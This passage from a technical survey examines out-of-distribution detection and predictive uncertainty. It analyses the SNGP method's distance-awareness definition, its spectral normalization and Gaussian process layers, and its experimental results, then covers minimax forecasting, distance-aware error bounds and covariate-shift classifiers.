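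In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) likewise report that leading OOD detectors are highly vulnerable to attack. Their detector takes the median score over noisy copies of an image and raises it when the scores vary little, provided the median is already high enough. Under attack, its AUC was up to 40 percentage points higher than that of earlier methods. They describe this resistance as empirical.

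A recent certificate limits a detector's false alarms but not the classifier's confidence. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) studies detectors that keep adapting to unlabelled inputs while in use. In a stress test, an attacker moved OOD inputs closer and closer to familiar ones. The certificate held throughout, with average false alarm rates between 4.5 and 5.8 per cent, but the share of OOD inputs that the detector caught fell from 61.5 to 0.4 per cent. A system that applied the minimax rule with this detector would then give nearly all OOD inputs the learned prediction, however confident that prediction was.

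## Distance awareness and the SNGP method

The certified networks in the previous section need OOD images to train on. Liu and colleagues wanted a single network that trains only on familiar inputs and still approaches the uniform prediction on unfamiliar ones. Their method, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), limits how much the hidden layers can distort distances between inputs and replaces the output layer with one whose uncertainty increases farther from the training data. Both changes are meant to give the network distance awareness, meaning that its predictive uncertainty rises with an input's distance from the training data.

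### Distance as a proxy for membership

The abstract of the 2020 paper calls distance awareness "a necessary condition" for minimax optimal uncertainty. The argument is that the minimax solution contains the domain probability, so a good model must be able to estimate that probability, at least implicitly. This requires a good notion of how far an input is from the training data.

The second step is plausible but not proven. Applying the minimax rule requires knowing whether an input belongs to the in-distribution region, and distance is only one kind of evidence about that. A clerk can tell which letters are foreign by reading the postmark, without comparing handwriting. The discriminator in ProoD doesn't measure distances either.

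Distance can be enough if a gap of known size separates OOD inputs from the training data, as in one of Garov and Chaudhuri's cases. But the size of the gap depends on how one records the input. Liu and colleagues ask for a "meaningful" distance, such as one based on how similar two sentences are in meaning, and leave the choice of distance to the user.

Distance awareness also does not specify how uncertain a model should be. A classifier whose confidence drops from 0.99 near the data to 0.98 far away is distance aware, but its predictions are nowhere near uniform.

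### A flaw in the definition

Formally, a predictive distribution is distance aware if some summary of it, such as its entropy, satisfies

$$u(x) = v\big(d(x, \mathcal{X}_{\text{IND}})\big), \qquad d(x, \mathcal{X}_{\text{IND}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\,\|x - x'\|^2,$$

where $v$ is a monotonic function and $x'$ is a random training input. The 2022 version drops the square.

The problem is that $d$ averages over all the training data. Suppose the inputs are numbers, with half of the training data in a tight cluster at $-5$ and half in another at $5$.

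| Input | Mean squared distance | Mean distance | Distance to nearest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (empty midpoint) | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 (cluster centre) | 50 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 (outside both clusters) | 125 | 10 | 5 |

Under the 2020 definition, the empty midpoint is closer to the training data than the centre of a cluster is. This is because the mean squared distance equals the squared distance from the overall mean of the data plus a constant. It therefore depends only on how far an input is from the overall mean, even if there are no data near the mean.

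Using the mean distance instead of the mean squared distance produces a tie on a line, and in a plane it can still give the wrong order. If the training inputs are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, their mean distance is 1 from the empty centre and 1.27 from a point on the circle, so the centre counts as closer to the training data.

Taken literally, the definition excludes the minimax solution. In the example with two clusters, the minimax rule gives confident predictions at $-5$ and 5 and the uniform prediction at 0 and 10, so any summary of the prediction has the same value at 0 and 10. Since $v$ is monotonic and 50 lies between 25 and 125, the summary must also have that value at 5, so it can't distinguish a confident prediction from a uniform one.

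Liu and colleagues give a Gaussian process with a radial kernel (explained below) as the classic example of a distance-aware model. Its variance is near zero at the two clusters and near its maximum at the midpoint, so it doesn't meet their definition here either. It behaves much more like the last column of the table.

Distance to the nearest training input avoids the problem and is presumably close to the intended meaning. But a single stray training example makes every input near it look familiar.

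### Feature collapse

An ordinary output layer computes each logit from the features and a list of weights, so its confidence depends on how far the features are from the decision boundary. The network will therefore be confident about an input far from the boundary, even if that input is also far from all the training data. In the 2022 version of their paper, Liu and colleagues recommend using distance to the boundary to find ambiguous inputs when no unfamiliar ones will arrive, and distance to the training data to guard against the worst case.

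Changing the output layer isn't enough, because it receives only the features. Suppose a network learns to tell 1 from 7 by the length of the bar at the top. If its features record nothing else, a letter T gets the same features as a 7 with an equally long bar, and no output layer can give the two different outputs. Mapping distinct inputs to the same place in feature space is called feature collapse. Liu et al. credit van Amersfoort et al. (2021) and Behrmann et al. (2021) with observing that deep networks often do this.

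They attribute the problem to the training loss. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the logits of the correct labels grow, so training stretches the feature space along the few directions that separate the labels. Differences in other directions don't help with the task, so the network can discard them. Discarding them does no harm on familiar inputs, but they may be the only sign that an input is unfamiliar.

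SNGP therefore tries to keep the hidden layers within two limits:

$$L_1\, \|x - x'\| \;\le\; \|h(x) - h(x')\| \;\le\; L_2\, \|x - x'\|, \qquad 0 < L_1 < L_2.$$

The lower limit prevents collapse, and the upper limit keeps a tiny change in the input, such as faint pixel noise, from moving the features far.

### Residual blocks and spectral normalization

Many modern networks consist of residual blocks, which add a learned correction to their input: $h(x) = x + g(x)$. Suppose $g$ never increases a distance by more than a factor $\alpha$. If two inputs are a distance $d$ apart, their corrections differ by at most $\alpha d$, so by the triangle inequality the outputs are between $(1-\alpha)d$ and $(1+\alpha)d$ apart. For a stack of $n$ blocks, the factors multiply:

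$$(1-\alpha)^n\, \|x - x'\| \;\le\; \|h(x) - h(x')\| \;\le\; (1+\alpha)^n\, \|x - x'\|.$$

The bound is useful only if $\alpha$ is small. The table shows the factors for eleven blocks.

| $\alpha$ | Lower factor | Upper factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.0005 | 86 |
| 0.9 | $10^{-11}$ | 1,165 |
| 1 | 0 | 2,048 |

With $\alpha = 0.9$, two inputs could be 10 units apart and have features only $10^{-10}$ apart without breaking the bound, a difference too small for any computer to use in practice. This is a worst case, and a trained network may preserve distances far better, but the theorem would not explain why. At $\alpha = 1$, which the printed proposition allows, there is no protection, because a block with $g(x) = -x$ maps every input to zero.

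SNGP controls $\alpha$ with spectral normalization. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. The activation functions in these networks don't increase distances, so a correction with a single layer of weights has an $\alpha$ no larger than that layer's spectral norm. After every training step, SNGP estimates the norm by power iteration, which multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose to turn the vector towards the direction of greatest stretch. If the estimate $\hat\lambda$ is above a chosen limit $c$, SNGP multiplies all the weights by $c/\hat\lambda$. For example, a matrix that stretches one direction by 3 and another by 0.5 has a norm of 3. A limit of 0.95 would reduce the two factors to 0.95 and 0.16.

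The theorem applies to whichever distance is used to limit the layers, which for images is usually the distance between pixel values. Liu and colleagues argue that this still gives some guarantee for distances in meaning. If adding the word "not" changes a sentence's meaning a hundred times as much as its surface form, the lower factor for meaning is a hundredth of the factor for form. The guarantee for meaning therefore varies between pairs of inputs and is weakest where a small change in form changes the meaning most.

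### The Gaussian process output layer

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Before seeing any data, it gives the function's value at every point a normal distribution with mean zero, and a kernel determines how strongly the values at two points are correlated. SNGP uses the radial basis function kernel on the hidden features,

$$k(h, h') = e^{-\|h - h'\|^2/2},$$

which is 1 for identical features, 0.61 at distance 1, 0.14 at distance 2 and 0.011 at distance 3. It is called a radial kernel because it depends only on distance. Each label's logit has its own process.

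The training data shift the function towards particular values nearby and reduce its variance there. Farther away, the correlation with every training point fades and the function returns to its starting distribution. Suppose there are two labels and one training point, where the logit is known to be exactly 4. At distance $r$ from that point, the logit has mean $4e^{-r^2/2}$ and variance $1 - e^{-r^2}$. The last column uses the previous section's approximation for the average prediction.

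| Distance | Mean logit | Variance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0 | 0.982 |
| 1 | 2.43 | 0.63 | 0.898 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.613 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.509 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 1.00 | 0.500 |

With $K$ labels, all the logits eventually have mean zero and the same variance. Nothing then favours one label over another, so the average prediction is exactly $1/K$ for each label. Fortuin, Collier and colleagues (2021) also attribute the uniform output to the prior's zero mean. Their paper, *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness*, extends SNGP to noisy labels and shares several authors with the original SNGP paper.

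In Kristiadi and colleagues' fix for ReLU networks, the mean kept rising and the variance had to grow faster than it. Here the mean falls to zero, so the prediction becomes uniform within a few units of distance instead of thousands.

The distances are between features, however, so the prediction is uniform on an unfamiliar input only if the hidden layers map that input far from the features of every training example.

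### Making the process cheap enough

An exact Gaussian process has to invert a matrix with one row and one column per training example. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the matrix would have 2.5 billion entries, and the work grows with the cube of the number of images. SNGP approximates the kernel with $D$ random Fourier features instead:

$$\Phi(h) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{D}}\, \cos(Wh + b).$$

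The algorithm draws the entries of $W$ from a standard normal distribution and those of $b$ uniformly between 0 and $2\pi$, then keeps them fixed. The approximation works because of the identity $2 \cos A \cos B = \cos(A-B) + \cos(A+B)$. The random shift in $b$ makes the second term average to zero, and averaging the first over the random weights gives the kernel $k(h,h') = e^{-\|h-h'\|^2/2}$. So for large $D$, the product $\Phi(h)^\top \Phi(h')$ is close to $k(h,h')$. The image experiments used $D = 1024$.

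The output layer is now an ordinary linear one, with logits $\Phi(h)^\top \beta_k$, and engineers can train it together with the rest of the network. The remaining task is to find out how uncertain the weights $\beta_k$ are. SNGP uses the Laplace approximation from the previous section, which here gives the covariance

$$\hat\Sigma_k = \Big(I + \sum_{i=1}^N p_{ik}(1-p_{ik})\, \Phi_i \Phi_i^\top\Big)^{-1},$$

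where $p_{ik}$ is the probability that the trained network gives label $k$ on training example $i$. The sum takes one pass through the data at the end of training.

Each example counts in proportion to $p_{ik}(1-p_{ik})$, so those with a predicted probability near 0 or 1 hardly count. Suppose 1,000 training examples have the same features. If the network gives their label a probability of 0.99, the variance of the logit there falls from 1 to about 0.09. If it gives 0.9999, the variance is still about 0.91. A network that fits its training data almost perfectly can therefore have a high variance even on that data, and the variance is then a poor measure of distance.

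To classify an input, SNGP computes its features and then a mean $m_k$ and a variance $\Phi^\top \hat\Sigma_k \Phi$ for each logit. The 2020 experiments drew ten sets of logits from these distributions and averaged the softmax probabilities. The 2022 version shrinks the logits as in the approximation from the previous section and applies the softmax once. Either way, the part of the network that takes the most computation runs only once per input, whereas an ensemble has to run several networks.

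### Cosines do not fade with distance

The exact kernel goes to zero with distance, but the cosines that approximate it don't. With a single feature $\cos(h)$, an input $2\pi$ away from a training point has the same feature value. Adding a second feature, $\cos(1.5h)$, moves the first exact repeat to $4\pi$. In general, a sum of finitely many cosines keeps returning arbitrarily close to its earlier values along any straight line. The mean and variance in SNGP depend on the input only through such cosines, so the prediction has no uniform limit unless the layer's output is constant.

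With 1,024 features, the near repeats are too far apart to matter for real inputs. The approximation error matters more. Far from a training point, where the true kernel is practically zero, the approximate kernel fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{D} = 0.031$, which is the exact kernel's value at a distance of 2.6. In the example with a single training point and a logit of 4, this error would typically move a distant prediction from 0.50 to about 0.53 or 0.47, a harmless change.

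The error can be larger in a trained network. Far from the data, the mean logit has a typical size of $\|\beta_k\|/\sqrt{D}$, which doesn't shrink with distance. If the output weights have a typical size of 3, distant logits are also around 3, and with two labels the confidence is about 0.93. The prior on the weights should keep them small, but Liu and colleagues set the corresponding penalty to zero in their 2020 experiments.

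The variance can also fail. In a model with 1,024 weights per label, a large and varied training set can determine all of the weights, and the variance is then low everywhere. An exact Gaussian process doesn't have this problem, because its uncertainty can always be higher away from the data.

Liu and colleagues noticed the fluctuations in a one-dimensional regression test and called them "periodic artifacts", but the approximation otherwise tracked the exact process closely. They also report that more accurate approximations of the kernel and the softmax average made no meaningful difference in early experiments. Those comparisons concern inputs that a network is likely to receive, for which the fluctuations may well be unimportant. The two-density method guarantees that every prediction beyond an explicit distance is nearly uniform, but SNGP has no such guarantee because of the fluctuations.

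### How the experiments departed from the theorem

The theorem about residual blocks requires $\alpha$ to be below 1, but Liu and colleagues set the limit on the spectral norm to 6 for the image networks because smaller limits reduced accuracy. A correction with a norm of 6 can cancel its input, so the theorem gives no lower bound on distances. They point out that their technique doesn't control the true norm of a convolution precisely, and that other parts of the network, such as batch normalization, also rescale the layers. The true factors may therefore be smaller or larger than 6. They recommend searching for the smallest limit that keeps the original accuracy.

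| Task | Limit on the spectral norm | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet | 6 | Hidden layers of a residual network |
| CLINC (requests to a chatbot) | 0.95 | One dense layer after the language model |
| Bacterial DNA | 10 | A convolution and a dense layer |

The other two rows don't fit the theorem either. For the chatbot task, they left the hidden layers of BERT, a pretrained language model, unchanged because they judged that pretraining had already taught it to preserve distances and that more constraints might do harm. The DNA network has one convolution, a pooling step and a dense layer, with no residual blocks.

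The theorem also requires the inputs and the features to have the same number of dimensions, which the 2022 version states and the 2020 version omits. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, and the 2020 network reduced it to 128 features before the Gaussian process. Any continuous map that does this for all possible images must send some different images to the same point. Liu and colleagues call strict distance preservation "both impossible and likely undesirable", since a classifier has to ignore some differences to generalize. They hope that real images occupy a much smaller space, on which the network can approximately preserve distances.

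The 2020 experiments also deliberately removed distance information by applying layer normalization before the Gaussian process. Layer normalization shifts and rescales each feature vector to a standard mean and spread, so $h$ and $2h$ become the same vector. Along a ray from the origin, the features of a ReLU network eventually grow in a fixed direction, so the normalized features converge to a single point. The prediction then converges to the output layer's prediction at that point, which may be confident. Liu and colleagues report that removing the normalization made little difference to the benchmark results.

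SNGP may still work well, but its performance on real data has to be determined by experiment. The 2020 paper raises the possibility that some other mechanism preserves the distances.

### Detection results in 2020

The method looks best on two-dimensional inputs. Liu and colleagues trained networks with twelve residual layers on two classes of points, arranged as two ovals or two crescents. Ensembles of ordinary networks were uncertain only near the boundary between the classes, and the same was largely true of a network with a Gaussian process layer but no spectral normalization. SNGP was uncertain everywhere away from the data, much like an exact Gaussian process.

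The main figure in the 2020 version, though, showed the variance of the logits for the Gaussian process methods and a measure of confidence for the ensembles, so the two groups weren't directly comparable. When Liu and colleagues plotted confidence for every method, the decision boundary had a stronger influence. Confidence is the more relevant measure because the minimax rule concerns the predicted probabilities. In the 2022 version, which uses confidence throughout, SNGP still resembles the exact Gaussian process.

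For images, they trained on CIFAR-10 and tested whether the network's uncertainty could pick out house numbers and CIFAR-100 photographs. For language, they used CLINC, a set of requests to a chatbot with 150 services, and 1,500 sentences that none of the services could handle. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over ten training runs. The area is large if a detector can flag many OOD inputs while flagging few others.

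| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | CLINC | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.781 | 0.835 | 0.757 | 3.9 ms |
| Spectral normalization only | 0.974 | 0.859 | 0.733 | 5.2 ms |
| Gaussian process layer only | 0.976 | 0.887 | 0.831 | 5.6 ms |
| SNGP (both) | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.880 | 6.3 ms |
| DUQ | 0.973 | 0.854 | 0.806 | 8.7 ms |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.964 | 0.888 | 0.862 | 38.1 ms |

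DUQ is an earlier method that compares an input's features with a centre for each class. SNGP had the best score in every column and ran in about a sixth of the ensemble's time. The two changes together did better than either alone. SNGP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.9 per cent, against 96.0 for the ordinary network. The experiments also covered corrupted versions of familiar images.

For the image tests, the detector didn't use the predicted probabilities. It used a score computed from the size of the logits,

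$$\frac{K}{K + \sum_{k} e^{z_k}},$$

which is lower the larger the logits are. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give 0.21, and logits of 102, 101 and 100 give practically zero, although the softmax probabilities are the same in both cases. A good result on this score shows that the network holds information about unfamiliarity. It doesn't show that the network gives an unfamiliar image a nearly uniform prediction.

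The chatbot test came closer to that, because it measured calibration on familiar and unrelated sentences together. The ECE was 0.024 for ordinary BERT, 0.014 for SNGP, 0.013 for the ensemble, and 0.075 with the Gaussian process layer alone.

### What the repeat experiments changed

Liu and colleagues reran the image experiments for the 2022 version, and the case for spectral normalization became much weaker. This time they used the highest predicted probability as the score and reported the AUC.

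| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.946 | 0.893 |
| Spectral normalization only | 0.945 | 0.894 |
| Gaussian process layer only | 0.964 | 0.902 |
| SNGP (both) | 0.960 | 0.902 |
| Ensemble of ten ordinary networks | 0.947 | 0.914 |
| Ensemble of ten SNGPs | 0.967 | 0.920 |

On CIFAR-10, all of the improvement came from the output layer. The change of score doesn't explain the difference from the 2020 results, because with the logit-based score, the AUC for house numbers was 0.984 for the Gaussian process layer alone and 0.982 for SNGP. A single SNGP also no longer beat the ensemble on CIFAR-100.

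Spectral normalization did seem to help on other tasks. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, it raised the AUC on house numbers from 0.835 to 0.846, although results varied by about 0.02 between training runs. In the DNA task, the network learned ten classes of bacteria and had to detect sixty others that biologists discovered later. All four versions would be poor detectors, with an AUC of 0.640 for the ordinary network, 0.654 with the Gaussian process layer, 0.658 with spectral normalization and 0.672 with both.

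Another test used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features are from the nearest class centre, allowing for how widely the training features spread in each direction. If SNGP's features preserved distance better, this score should work better on them. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, its AUC was 0.891 on the ordinary network's features but only 0.742 on SNGP's. The AUC was also low, at 0.767, for a network with the Gaussian process layer but no spectral normalization. Liu and colleagues suspect that SNGP's features keep more information about image backgrounds, and that this makes the score less accurate. A variant that subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole raised SNGP's AUC to 0.899.

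Data augmentation may be a better way to teach a network which distances matter. It trains the network on altered copies of each image, such as rotated ones, so that the features stop reacting to changes that don't affect the meaning. With one such method, AugMix, the Gaussian process layer alone reached 0.978 on house numbers and 0.927 on CIFAR-100, and adding spectral normalization gave 0.976 and 0.925. Liu and colleagues see augmentation and spectral normalization as complementary. Augmentation gives stronger protection near the training examples, but someone has to know which changes are harmless, which is hard for DNA sequences.

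### Its standing in 2026

In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg rate SNGP medium to high for both OOD detection and calibration. "High" means comparable to deep ensembles on the standard tests, and "medium" means clearly better than the highest softmax probability but worse than ensembles. They rate deep ensembles high for both. They rate DUQ and two related methods, DDU and DUE, high for OOD detection and medium to high for calibration.

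The rival methods DUE and DDU came after the 2020 paper and, as Liu and colleagues describe them, keep SNGP's idea of regularizing the hidden layers by their spectral norm. DUE puts a different kind of Gaussian process on top of the features, while DDU estimates the density of the features directly. Liu and colleagues argued in 2022 that such methods were too computationally demanding for tasks with very many labels, such as ImageNet. On ImageNet, SNGP's accuracy was 76.1 per cent, compared with 76.2 for an ordinary network.

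The survey's rating is not independent evidence, because its source for SNGP is the 2022 paper by the method's developers. Its source for the rival methods is also a paper that introduced one of them. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that their ratings combine studies with different networks and data sets, and they recommend two standard test suites, OpenOOD and Uncertainty Baselines, as an outside check. Only OpenOOD is independent of SNGP's developers, because Zachary Nado, the lead author of Uncertainty Baselines, also co-wrote the 2022 SNGP paper, whose experiments used the Uncertainty Baselines code.

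## Limiting nature's choices and measuring regret

SNGP's predictions gradually become uniform as an input moves away from the training data, but the minimax argument behind the method does not justify a gradual change. If nature may choose any label probabilities outside the training region, the best forecast is already uniform at the region's edge. The best forecast depends on distance only if something limits how far nature can move the label probabilities.

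### A limit on how fast probabilities change

Suppose there are two labels. The true probability of the first is 0.9 at the nearest training point and can change by at most 0.1 per unit of distance. At distance 2, it must lie between 0.7 and 1. By Topsøe's theorem, the forecast with the lowest worst-case expected log loss is the distribution in this range with the highest entropy, which gives the first label a probability of 0.7. Its worst-case expected loss is 0.611 nats.

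At distance $d$, the minimax forecast is therefore

$$p(d) = \max(0.5,\; 0.9 - 0.1\,d).$$

The forecast falls to one half at distance 4 and stays there. The Brier score gives the same forecasts. If the forecaster minimizes the worst-case excess loss instead, the forecast falls much more slowly.

| Distance | Possible true probabilities | Lowest worst-case loss (both scores) | Lowest worst-case excess log loss | Lowest worst-case excess Brier loss |
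|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.7 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.3 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 9 | 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With more labels, the forecast that minimizes the worst-case loss becomes uniform once the permitted change is at least as large as the biggest gap between any label's probability and the uniform probability $1/K$. For a digit classifier that gives one label a probability of 0.91 at the nearest training point, this happens at a distance of 8.1 from that point.

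A smoothness constraint links nature's choices at neighbouring inputs, which can make it invalid to solve the game one input at a time. With two labels, this method still works because nature can choose the allowed probability closest to one half at every input without the resulting function changing faster than the constraint permits.

Several training points narrow the range further. If two of them lie 10 units apart and have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the minimax forecast between them falls from 0.9 to 0.5 over the first 4 units, stays at 0.5 for 3 units, and then falls to 0.2 over the last 3. The prediction is uniform in the empty middle stretch, although such a stretch can be the closest to the data by the averaged distance in the SNGP paper.

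These results depend on the assumed limit on how fast the probability can change. If it could change by 0.4 per unit, it might be 0.1 at distance 2, and the forecast of 0.7 would then have an expected log loss of 1.12, above the guaranteed maximum of 0.611. Training data cannot confirm the limit in regions they don't cover, and the probability may change quickly even between familiar inputs, since one short stroke can turn a 1 into a 7.

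### Error bounds that grow with distance

The same assumption gives error bounds for regression, where a network predicts a number. Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025), in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, let nature choose any function $f$ that fits the training data to within the noise and changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Suppose the trained network $\hat f$ obeys the same limit and reproduces the observed value at the nearest training input $\tau$. If $\tau$ is a distance $d$ from the new input $x$, then

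$$|f(x) - \hat f(x)| \le |f(x) - f(\tau)| + |f(\tau) - \hat f(\tau)| + |\hat f(\tau) - \hat f(x)| \le 2Ld + \epsilon_{\max},$$

where $\epsilon_{\max}$ is the largest possible noise. With $L = 0.5$ and noise of up to 0.1, the bound is 2.1 at distance 2 and 10.1 at distance 10.

The factor of two arises because nature chooses after the network has finished training, and the network's predictions may have drifted in the wrong direction. A forecaster who repeated the observed value at $\tau$ would have an error of at most $Ld + \epsilon_{\max}$, or 1.1 at distance 2.

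Ataei and colleagues call the general bound trivial and tighten it with networks that contain splines, which are curves made of polynomial pieces joined at points called knots. The knots come from the training inputs. If a spline of straight pieces passes exactly through the true values at knots $a$ and $b$, and the true function's second derivative is at most $M$, the error between the knots is at most

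$$\frac{M}{2}\,|(x-a)(x-b)|.$$

With $M = 1$ and knots 2 units apart, the error never exceeds 0.5. In one set of tests, up to 8.2 per cent of true values fell outside the bounds of DAREK, an earlier method from *Distance-Aware Error for Spline Networks* (2025). The new method, K-DAREK, eliminated these violations. Both methods need a known limit on how fast the true function can change.

DAREK has another weakness when inputs have several coordinates. Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman (2026), in *Draining Fictitious Knots*, trace it to the network handling each coordinate separately. If the knots are the training points $(-1, 0)$ and $(1, 2)$, the interpolation part of the bound is zero whenever the first coordinate is $-1$ or $1$ and the second is $0$ or $2$. It is therefore also zero at $(-1, 2)$ and $(1, 0)$, where there are no data. With $m$ knots in $n$ dimensions, the bound treats $m^n$ points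 as knots, although only $m$ of them are training points.

Zero error at these fictitious knots is unjustified even if the true function has the form $g(x_1) + h(x_2)$, because the two observations would determine only the sum of the function's values at $(-1, 2)$ and $(1, 0)$, not each value.

The 2026 repair leaves the bound $u(x)$ unchanged in a small box around each real knot. Elsewhere, it uses

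$$\max\Big\{u(x),\; \eta\,\frac{d(x)}{\Delta}\Big\},$$

where $d(x)$ is the distance to the nearest real knot, $\Delta$ is the distance from that knot to the nearest fictitious one, and $\eta$ sets the slope. The second term rises steadily with distance and fills in the false low points. Ataei and colleagues prove that a steep enough slope restores distance awareness.

The repair made uncertainty rise more often in the direction away from the nearest knot. On a function of two variables, uncertainty rose in that direction more than 99 per cent of the time, up from between 84 and 87 per cent. In a 100-dimensional face-location task, the share rose from about 96 per cent to between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent. Ensembles scored close to 50 per cent on both tasks, which is what random directions would give.

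The repaired estimate is never below the original, so it keeps whatever guarantee the original had. However, the added term is not itself an error bound, because its size at a fictitious knot depends on the chosen slope and not on how wrong the network could be there.

### Requiring nature to match training averages

Nature's choices can also be limited without a distance measure. *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* (Liu and Ziebart, 2014) requires nature's label probabilities to reproduce certain averages measured on the training data. For digit images, one such average might be the brightness of a given pixel, counted only for images labeled 7. (Anqi Liu is not the Liu who led the work on SNGP.)

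The training inputs have density $p_{\text{tr}}(x)$ and the test inputs $p_{\text{te}}(x)$. The method requires knowing both densities or estimating them from unlabelled inputs. Nature chooses the label distribution to maximize the log loss on the test inputs, but must match the averages on the training inputs. By a theorem of Grünwald and Dawid, the minimax forecast is the label distribution with the highest average entropy over the test inputs among those that match these averages.

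To find it, give each average a multiplier and collect the multipliers in a vector $\theta$. If $f(x,y)$ lists the quantities being averaged, the forecast $q$ at each input maximizes

$$p_{\text{te}}(x)\, H(q) + p_{\text{tr}}(x) \sum_y q_y\, \theta^\top f(x,y).$$

Dividing by $p_{\text{te}}(x)$ leaves the entropy plus a weighted average of the label scores, and a softmax maximizes an expression of that form:

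$$p(y \mid x) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{p_{\text{tr}}(x)}{p_{\text{te}}(x)}\; \theta^\top f(x,y)\right).$$

The result is an ordinary classifier with its logits multiplied by the density ratio. The table shows the effect on two labels whose logits differ by 3 before scaling.

| Training density divided by test density | Scaled difference | Probability of the favoured label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.998 |
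| 1 | 3 | 0.953 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.818 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.574 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 |

Nature can change the label probabilities with little effect on the averages where training inputs are rare, so the forecast has to be cautious there. Where there are no training inputs, nature can choose any label probabilities, and the forecast is uniform, as in the unrestricted game.

If a share $\varepsilon$ of test inputs comes from another source and the rest from the training distribution, the density ratio equals the domain probability divided by $1-\varepsilon$. Like any ratio of two densities, it does not depend on the choice of coordinates.

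Liu and Ziebart tested the method on four small data sets with two labels each. They drew 50 deliberately biased training samples from each data set, along with unbiased test samples. On their base-2 logarithmic scale, a uniform prediction, which ignores the inputs, scores exactly 1. Their classifier scored better than 1 on all four data sets. Ordinary logistic regression and a version with reweighted training examples scored significantly worse than 1 on three of them. On the fourth, which concerned nursery school applications, the patterns in the biased samples also held in the test samples, and these two less cautious methods predicted better than Liu and Ziebart's classifier.

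### When the density ratio is too cautious

How cautious the classifier is depends partly on which averages nature has to match. *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift* (Liu, Fathony and Ziebart, 2017) compares two versions of the classifier on artificial data. The log loss on test inputs was 0.74 when nature had to match only the averages of the inputs, and 0.53 when it also had to match the averages of their squares and cubes, because the extra constraints left nature less freedom where the training and test distributions overlapped. The paper's kernel method extends this to a very large number of averages without computing each one.

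In high dimensions, the density ratio can be close to zero for nearly every test input. Suppose each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 in the training inputs and 1.5 in the test inputs. At a typical test input, the ratio is then about $e^{-0.22n}$ in $n$ dimensions, which is 0.80 for one dimension, 0.11 for ten and $3 \times 10^{-10}$ for a hundred. A logit difference of 3, multiplied by these ratios, gives probabilities of 0.92, 0.58 and 0.50. Liu and Ziebart (2017), in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views*, acknowledge that their earlier method can become uninformative in this way.

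Their remedy is to replace the training density in the ratio with a broader density $p_{\text{gen}}$, which describes where the training averages are assumed to hold. If $p_{\text{gen}}$ is the training density, the classifier is the cautious one from 2014. If it is the test density, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the method reduces to reweighting the training examples. In a two-dimensional example with noisy labels, the log loss on test data improved as $p_{\text{gen}}$ became broader, but worsened when $p_{\text{gen}}$ reached the test density. The training labels cannot show which $p_{\text{gen}}$ is best, because $p_{\text{gen}}$ is an assumption about labels outside the training region.

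The opposite problem occurs where training inputs are much more common than test inputs. The ratio is then large and the classifier becomes overconfident. Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu (2023), in *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, avoid this by using two weights,

$$\alpha(x) = \min\!\left(C\,\frac{p_{\text{tr}}(x)}{p_{\text{te}}(x)},\, 1\right), \qquad \beta(x) = \min\!\left(\frac{p_{\text{te}}(x)}{p_{\text{tr}}(x)},\, C\right).$$

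The first multiplies the logits and the second multiplies the training examples. With $C = 10$, the classifier keeps its full confidence on inputs that are up to ten times as common in testing as in training. At a training-to-test density ratio of 0.05, $\alpha$ is 0.5, so a logit difference of 3 gives a probability of 0.818. The prediction still approaches uniform as the ratio approaches zero. No training example gets a weight above ten, which keeps a few unusual examples from dominating the fit.

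### Minimax risk classifiers

The double-weighting method belongs to a family called minimax risk classifiers. Their main attraction is that training produces an upper limit on the classifier's error along with the classifier. Mazuelas, Romero and Grünwald (2022), in *Minimax Risk Classifiers with 0-1 Loss*, let nature choose the distribution of both inputs and labels from the set

$$\mathcal{U} = \big\{p : \big|\mathbb{E}_p[\Phi(x,y)] - \tau\big| \le \lambda\big\}.$$

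Here $\Phi$ is a list of quantities computed from an input and its label, $\tau$ holds their averages over the training data, and $\lambda$ holds a margin of error for each average. The classifier minimizes the highest error probability over this set.

In the simplest case, a single average defines the set $\mathcal{U}$ of distributions nature can choose from. Suppose a clerk's fixed rule for telling 1 from 7 is right on 92 per cent of 1,000 independent examples. By a standard inequality, its true accuracy is within 4.3 percentage points of this figure with a probability of at least 95 per cent. $\mathcal{U}$ then contains every distribution on which the rule is right between 87.7 and 96.3 per cent of the time, so following the rule guarantees an error of at most 12.3 per cent. No other classifier can guarantee less, because nature could make the rule fail at random 12.3 per cent of the time,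 regardless of the input.

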